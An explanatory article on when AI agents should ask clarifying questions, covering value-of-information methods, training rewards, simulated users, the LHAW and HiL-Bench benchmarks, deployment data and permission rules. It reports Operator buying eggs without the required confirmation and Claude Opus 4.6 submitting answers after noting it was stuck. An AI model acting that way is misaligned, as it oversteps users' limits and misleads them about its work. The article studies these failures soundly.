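REVOIR's largest gains came from a simulated household in which an agent cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. The table gives results for users whose preferences were not among the training data or examples:

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never ask | 28.6% | 0 |
| Model prompted normally | 34.3% | 2.3 |
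| Model fine-tuned to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always ask | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, whole sets of preferences | 33.0% | 2.0 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Model told every preference | 65.5% | 0 |

For users whose preferences did appear in the examples or training data, REVOIR satisfied 58.8 percent, compared with 44.1 percent for the fine-tuned model. It again asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

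The results in the REVOIR rows depend heavily on how the model represents its uncertainty. The first two versions used the same rule for deciding whether to ask. In the first, the assistant considered six complete sets of preferences at a time and did no better than the normally prompted model. In the second, it kept a separate probability for each preference and satisfied 16 points more with almost the same number of questions. Examples of other users' preferences added another 6 to 7 points.

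So the large gain over the fine-tuned model doesn't show that value of information alone is responsible. If many people have similar tastes, an assistant that uses this fact can make good guesses before it asks anything. REVOIR even beat the model that always asked, which suggests that it made better use of what it learned. The figures for the other methods came from an earlier paper, so those methods did not have REVOIR's bookkeeping.

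Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for each question by hand at 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference scores 1, so any question that the assistant expected to raise satisfaction by more than 0.05 percentage points was worth asking. The assistant still stopped after about two questions, although a model that knew every preference did 9.5 points better. Part of that gap may come from planning, but the assistant probably also underestimated how much it could still learn.

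Looking only one question ahead, as REVOIR and the method from *Value of Information* both do, could have the same effect.

### Can models do it without the calculation?

The REVOIR paper found that more reasoning didn't lead a model to weigh up its questions when it had no explicit procedure for doing so. When GPT-5.4-mini answered the ambiguous questions as an ordinary agent, it asked very few clarifying questions above low reasoning effort, and its answers improved little and inconsistently. The paper suggests that the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer instead of considering whether it needed to ask.

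In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models can identify the valuable questions. Four models planned deliveries, shifts and similar operations for someone who knew facts missing from the records. A solver, a program that finds the best plan, computed how much each fact mattered. The researchers then paired facts that changed the best plan with similar facts that did not. In one task, a 10:00 return deadline for the first of two vehicles changed the routes, but a 10:40 deadline for the second did not.

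Before submitting a first plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 percent of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41 percent of the look-alikes. This small preference disappeared on the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37 percent of the facts that mattered.

The agents could use a solver too. Before asking about the first vehicle, an agent could have changed that vehicle's return time, solved the problem again and checked whether the plan changed. This crude value-of-information calculation would have screened out many useless questions. But the agent would first have had to consider that the return time might be wrong, and a language model's list of intentions has the same limitation.

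The tasks also include facts that an assistant looking one question ahead would miss. In the vehicle example, a 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride changed the best plan only after the other missing facts were known.

### Training a model to ask

Explicitly calculating whether a question is worth asking takes a lot of computing. On the ambiguous questions, REVOIR with the 8B model used about 11,000 to 21,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per request, compared with 2,600 for an ordinary agent. Training can do much of this computation in advance.

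Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions for a larger agent. After the agent uses a tool, the small model either writes a question or indicates that none is needed. During training, its reward for a question was how much the answer raised the probability the small model gave to the user's true goal. Asking nothing earned zero, so a question that lowered this probability scored worse than no question.

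They tested it on a version of tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which the requests were vague. The success rate rose from 23.6 to 27.3 percent, averaged over five agents and two domains, with 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained model more than four times the size, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the success rate fell slightly, to 23.0 percent.

The gain is modest, amounting to fewer than three extra successes for a typical agent on the 115 retail tasks and fewer than three on the 50 airline tasks. Missing information also wasn't the agents' main problem. One agent succeeded on 15.4 percent of tasks without questions, 17.8 percent with the trained model's help and 18 percent when it had the full request from the start.

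Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, train a single model to both ask and answer. One reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. Another is +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, −0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one, and 0 for not asking about a clear one.

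Under the second reward, asking scores 0.6 more than not asking when a request is ambiguous and 0.3 less when it is clear. By the threshold formula, this reward alone trains the model to ask when the probability of ambiguity is above 0.3 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3), or one in three, whether the request is trivial or dangerous.

On questions about financial tables, the larger of the two models asked about 87 percent of ambiguous requests and 26 percent of clear ones. Because only 16 percent of requests in the dataset are ambiguous, about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary at these rates.

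Each approach needs something different:

| Approach | Preparation | Work for each request | Cost of a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Value of Information* | A list of possible answers | Many calls to the model | Set by hand |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | None, though examples of other users help | Many calls to the model | Set by hand |
| Deng and colleagues | 500 recorded sessions, the users' true goals and a simulated user | A call to a small model after each tool use | None |
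| Li and colleagues | Thousands of requests with correct answers and ambiguity labels, a simulated user, and about 22 hours on eight high-end chips | Little | Fixed by the training rewards |

A developer with one high-volume service and good records might reasonably choose training. Explicit calculation is better for an assistant whose tasks and stakes vary, because the developer can change the penalty for asking a question or the ratings of the outcomes without retraining the model.

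### Simulated users

In most of these experiments, a language model played the user. This makes it affordable to run thousands of conversations, but simulated users behave differently from people in ways that affect how much a question is worth.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 tau-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were too cooperative and gave complete information early, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users asked questions in 18.8 percent of their turns and human users in 9.8 percent. The simulated users were also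 about twice as likely to use polite phrases such as "please".

Deng and colleagues found that if the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any question, the model learns to ask generic questions and is still rewarded. They used a strict simulated user instead, which gave information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. This fixes that problem, but the strict user differs from real people, who sometimes volunteer information and sometimes answer a good question badly.

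In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each sentence in a simulated user's replies a 40 percent chance of being replaced with "[inaudible]". A small model trained on complete replies succeeded 12.7 percentage points less often on customer-service tasks and 10.9 points less often on booking tasks. Training it on the damaged replies didn't reliably help. Telling it that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a damaged reply but hardly changed its success rate.

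The agents had trouble identifying what was missing, and marked as missing about half of the details they had already received. Bao and colleagues got better results by having the agent write down what the task needed and what the agent still lacked, then using these notes during training to assign credit to individual steps. On booking tasks with damaged replies, this raised the success rate from 74.8 to 81.5 percent. But three runs of the same configuration differed by as much as 6.1 points, which makes the improvement less certain.

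Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against nine human volunteers, who read recorded conversations. The volunteers and the simulated user agreed about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. In most of the other cases, the simulated user rejected an answer that the volunteers would have accepted. The researchers also checked the language model that scored the answers by having people compare pairs of them. The volunteers saw no difference in 39 of 96 pairs, and they agreed with the model on 41 of the other 57. That is better than chance but too rough to confirm differences of one or two hundredths between methods.

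In another test, the user gave a dismissive reply, such as "Just go with your best guess", 20 percent of the time. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers when its first answer was final, so it doesn't need perfectly attentive users. But nobody in the study used the assistant for a task of their own.

Tang and colleagues collected live replies from 19 people who answered a planning agent and rejected its bad plans. After a wrong plan, 43 percent of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 percent of a simulated user's. These omissions matter most for an assistant that acts first and relies on corrections.

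In the example with Dana, acting first was worth 0.95 because the assistant could learn exactly what the user wanted from any correction. Suppose some users reply only "No, that's not right." The assistant then knows only that the user doesn't want a video call, and its next best guess, lunch, has a 60 percent chance of being right. If 7 percent of corrections are like this, acting first is worth about 0.94, still more than the 0.9 for asking. If 43 percent are, it is worth about 0.86, so the assistant should ask. An assistant that learned about corrections from simulated users would act too soon with real ones.

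## Do today's AI agents ask when they should?

Most people use agents that decide for themselves whether to ask, without calculating what a question is worth. Two benchmarks from 2026 test that decision by removing information the agent needs and providing a simulated user who can supply it.

### Tasks with something missing

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that agents could already complete, or at least get halfway through, from MCP-Atlas (using software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing programs). A language model picked out pieces of the instructions, such as a file's location or the required format, and deleted one or two. The researchers then ran agents on the shortened instructions several times. Of the 285 variants they kept, the agents always failed on 121, succeeded only sometimes on 94, and reliably filled the gap themselves on 70,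 where asking would interrupt the user needlessly.

The simulated user answered only questions about the deleted pieces and otherwise told the agent to use its judgment. Each table cell starts with the percentage of trials in which the agent asked something. The parentheses give the percentages of variants solved in at least one of three attempts, first when the agent couldn't ask and then when it could.

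| Model | Software tools | Office work | Program repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 (47 → 78) | 48 (32 → 39) | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 (39 → 71) | 79 (29 → 35) | 11 (79 → 79) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 (46 → 72) | 18 (32 → 37) | 12 (69 → 73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 (44 → 65) | 32 (32 → 36) | 0 (73 → 72) |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 (42 → 74) | 87 (34 → 40) | 81 (69 → 91) |

Asking helped a great deal on the software-tool tasks, but no model matched its score with full instructions, which ranged from 87 to 100 percent. How often a model asks varies with the kind of task. Sonnet 4.5 asked in most office trials but hardly ever when repairing programs. Its rate also depends on the test. On a smaller set of the same office tasks, Gulati and colleagues found that Sonnet asked in 23 percent of sessions instead of 79 percent. Any claim that a model asks too little should therefore include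 the prompt and the tasks used.

Pu and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as over-clarifying. A language model that judged the transcripts found unnecessary questions in 38 percent of the GPT-5.2 trials that included a question, compared with 8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. On the software-tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet both improved by 32 points, but GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question. Asking did help GPT-5.2 in program repair, where it gained 22 points and Sonnet gained none. Whether it asks too much depends on how much each question bothers the user, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

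The researchers did test whether an agent would respond to a description of that bother. They added a sentence about the user to Sonnet's prompt and counted its questions in 300 software-tool trials:

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions | Gain in average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
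| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Present and waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The score is the share of a task's checkpoints that the agent completed, so a gain of 16.7 points over 300 trials equals about 50 whole tasks. The 124 questions for the busy user added about 0.40 of a task each. Each extra question added 0.32 of a task between 124 and 186 questions, but only 0.09 between 186 and 266. If a user would give up a fifth of a task to avoid one question, the prompt that said nothing, which led to 186 questions, was the best of the four.

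Sonnet adjusted in the right direction, but it didn't drop only the useless questions. The warning about a busy user also lost 6.6 points.

### Gaps that appear only during the work

In LHAW, the instructions have a gap from the start. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests gaps that an agent usually finds only once it is working. Annotators put three to five "blockers" into each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database-query tasks. A blocker can be a missing value, an ambiguous request or contradictory instructions. For example, a query has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". On the query tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 11 percent of the blockers when it had only the task description, and about 61 percent when it also had access to the database.

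An agent can ask at any time. It gets the missing information if the question targets a blocker, and otherwise the reply "irrelevant question". The researchers score its questions in two ways. Recall is the share of blockers it asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that hit a blocker. The overall score, Ask-F1, combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

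An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five blockers has 80 percent recall and 8 percent precision, so it scores only 14.5 percent. The formula gives a needless question about the same weight as a missed blocker.

The pass rates below again count a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and task | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
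| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, queries | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, queries | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, queries | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, queries | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
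| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Pass rates fall sharply partly because the tasks are designed so that one unresolved blocker is enough to fail. An agent that asks about each of four blockers with an independent probability of 0.6 would find all four only 13 percent of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts 34 percent of the time. That is close to how Gemini and Claude did on queries. Such agents ask about most of what they need to and still fail most tasks. The GPT models missed about three-quarters of the blockers or more, which is a more basic problem.

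Ask-F1 is also a questionable measure of which agent is more useful. On programming tasks, GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude but solved only 2 of 150 tasks, while Claude solved about 14. Claude lost points because three out of four of its questions missed. A user who strongly disliked questions might still prefer GPT-5.4, but neither agent would be much use to them.

Every HiL-Bench task has blockers, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent refrains from asking when the instructions are complete. LHAW's 70 solvable variants are better for testing that.

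These models date from late 2025 and early 2026. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, also had trouble choosing which questions to ask in the planning study by Tang, Fan and colleagues.

### How training could teach the wrong habit

Suppose an agent in training earns 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else, and nobody is there to answer questions. A guess that is right one time in five then earns 0.2 on average, while stopping to ask earns nothing. The agent learns to guess, even when a wrong guess would do a real user far more harm than a question. Trinh and colleagues make a similar argument about benchmarks. Most benchmarks give complete instructions and score only the result, so a lucky guess counts as much as an answer the agent confirmed.

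Some of their evidence fits this account. They had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs. In 45 percent of the failures that the classifier labeled as alignment problems, Claude Opus 4.6 had written in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Under a reward like the one above, an agent that knows it is stuck loses nothing by submitting. More thinking doesn't seem to help either, since GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification even at higher reasoning effort in the REVOIR experiments. But none of this isolates the cause, which would require comparing two copies of a model, one trained with somebody to ask and one without.

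Trinh and colleagues came closest to such a test when they trained Qwen3 32B, an openly available model, to ask. It earned 0.3 for each question that identified a new blocker, lost 0.1 for each one that did not, and got a final bonus equal to the share of blockers it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it improved in recall and precision on 30 new tasks and solved more of them. Training on queries also helped with programming, and vice versa. This shows that a reward can change how a model asks, but not that an ordinary reward made other models silent.

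A reward for asking can teach an agent to ask too many questions. With an average of 3.8 blockers per task, each one found adds about 0.26 to the final bonus, so a hit is worth 0.56 in total and a miss loses 0.1. By the threshold formula, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 0.1 ÷ 0.66 = 15 percent chance of hitting a blocker. At that threshold, about six out of seven questions would be useless. That may be acceptable when one missed blocker ruins the task, but an agent that asked this readily on other tasks would annoy its users.

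Rewarding a model for asking can teach it to ask when it doesn't need to. Li, Wu and Meng found some evidence of this: their larger model asked questions about a quarter of the requests that were already clear. Training with a simulated user who always answers and never gets tired makes the problem worse, unless the designer subtracts some reward for each question. GPT-5.2's high rates of asking in LHAW look like the result of such training, but this is a guess, because the benchmark can't show how OpenAI trained the model.

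### How often deployed agents stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real use, mostly of its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. Across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks got harder, the rate at which it stopped on its own also rose faster than the rate at which people interrupted it.

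That is the right direction, since a complex request leaves more room for misunderstanding. Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't show Claude Code stopped at the right moments. Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before acting, may also have affected the figures.

Another 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted by reason, give a better idea of what the questions were for:

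| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
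| To get passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 12 percent of stops that were for passwords and access are easy to justify, because the agent could not continue without an answer. Some of the interruptions that supplied context or a correction answered questions the agent should have asked. Others corrected mistakes that no question would have prevented, so 32 percent is an upper limit on the share of interruptions that reflect a missed question. That figure excludes missed questions that nobody noticed.

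People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and this rose to more than 40 percent by their 750th session. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the increase in interruptions could have other causes. Someone who has turned off approval requests can no longer object by rejecting one, so they have to interrupt instead. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks.

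Human interventions per session among Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These users are unusually expert, and the figures don't separate improvements in the models from improvements in how people used them.

The company's data on other agents built with its models, for coding and other work, show that people check less as tasks get harder. Claude judged that a person was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. So an agent's own judgment about when to stop matters most on hard tasks, where people also rely on it most.

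Comparable figures from other companies are harder to interpret. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that about 7 percent of chats in its Auto-review mode interrupt the user at least once. In this mode, a separate program checks the agent's actions for risk and sends its objections back to the agent, which can often find a safer way to proceed. The 7 percent therefore measures the share of chats in which these checks lead to an interruption, not how often the agent is unsure what the user wants.

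### Rules about when to ask

Developers require agents to ask before certain actions, however confident the agent is. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes how the company chose these actions for Operator, an agent that used a web browser for people. OpenAI ranked actions by how much harm they could do to the user or others and by how easily someone could undo them. Operator could look for shoes by itself, but it had to ask the user to confirm before buying them, sending an email or deleting a calendar event.

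OpenAI's newer Dots, personal agents that keep working in the background, have similar rules. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, when Dots do research unprompted, they use only tools that can't change anything. Users can write rules that block an action or require approval for it, and they must always do some sensitive steps themselves, such as changing a password. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, a Dot noticed that its user was working through dinner, suggested two deliveries with prices, and waited for a choice. It then prepared the order and waited again for approval, which protected the user against a mistake in the order.

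A Dot makes purchases through ChatGPT Wallet. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the payment with a check such as a fingerprint (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*).

Coding agents differ in which actions require the user's permission. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, describes a mode in which the coding agent Codex can edit files in its workspace and run routine commands, but has to ask before it uses the internet or works outside the workspace. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry lists permission requests for shell commands, file edits, and reading files outside the starting folder. Anthropic has since replaced most of these requests with an automated check. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a simpler setting, in which users can choose "Always ask"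 or let ChatGPT read from an app without asking.

In the threshold model, these rules determine in advance whether the agent acts. Unwanted research with read-only tools does almost no harm, so the threshold for acting is near zero. For a purchase, the rule sets the threshold above any possible level of confidence. Leaving password changes to the user removes the option of acting, as the Electric Elves users' prohibitions did.

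A rule that makes an agent ask before buying limits the harm from errors in its confidence, though it looks wasteful when the agent is nearly certain. Suppose an unwanted purchase is 100 times as bad as a needless question. The agent should then buy without asking only if the probability that the user wants the purchase is above 100 ÷ 101, or about 0.99. An agent that estimates 0.995 would go ahead. If its estimate is right, asking is worse than buying by about 0.5 units, where 1 unit is the bother of one needless question. If the true probability is 0.83, which is how often GPT-5.6 Sol was right in the study that found it 98.5 percent confident, buying is worse than asking by about 16 units. So the rule is worthwhile if more than about 3 percent of the agent's confident purchases are misjudged this badly.

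The loss from an unnecessary question is never more than 1 unit, while the loss from an overconfident action grows with the stakes. Fixed rules therefore make most sense for actions that can do a lot of harm, and those seem to be rare. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only before those would ask about once every 125 actions. An agent that asks before every shell command asks far more often, and people soon approve its requests out of habit.

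Such rules are weak because they use the type of action as a proxy for the stakes. A rule about purchases treats a bag of onions and a plane ticket alike. A rule about the workspace makes Codex ask before it looks up a web page, but lets it overwrite the only copy of someone's notes if they are in the workspace. A spending limit would reflect the stakes better than a rule covering all purchases, though it still wouldn't account for the harm of buying an inexpensive but wrong medicine.

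These rules also don't help much with the gaps in LHAW and HiL-Bench. A coding agent can get approval for every command and still write a query that uses the wrong definition of "quick".

### A dozen eggs for $31

An agent may also break a rule that requires it to ask. In February 2025, *Washington Post* technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported that Operator had spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first, according to AARP. It was supposed to ask before any purchase. Fowler wrote in the NZ Herald that OpenAI admitted Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company was looking into why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

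Asking Fowler first would have prevented the purchase. If the order lost Fowler $31 and a needless question would have bothered him as much as losing 50 cents, Operator should have bought the eggs without asking only if it was more than 98 percent sure he wanted them at that price.

The harm was small, but other mistakes in OpenAI's tests were more serious. In 100 sample tasks, according to Sherwood News, Operator made a consequential mistake 13 percent of the time, such as emailing the wrong person or setting a medication reminder for the wrong date. OpenAI said its safeguards cut that rate by about 90 percent. That still leaves roughly one such mistake in every 77 tasks, which is a lot for an agent someone uses every day.

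OpenAI's response to Fowler included better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask. This suggests that Operator had to recognize for itself that the rule applied. The guarantee that Friday would obey its users' prohibitions was also weak, because Friday had to recognize when a prohibition applied.

ChatGPT Wallet requires the user's approval regardless of the agent's judgment. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase, and the agent never has the card details. If a Dot wrongly concludes that its user has already agreed, it still can't supply their fingerprint. However, the user can approve a purchase without checking it.

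Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI opened Dots to its cheaper Plus plan on December 2, 2026, and that Plus users in the United States got Wallet too. According to Steele, the company intends to give the agents more control over purchases eventually. A record of approvals would support relaxing the rule only if the user wanted the purchases. If a user approved 300 in a row and wanted every one, the true rate of unwanted purchases would probably be below 1 percent, which is about what the threshold of 0.99 requires. But people may approve purchases out of habit, so returns and cancellations would be better evidence because they take some effort.
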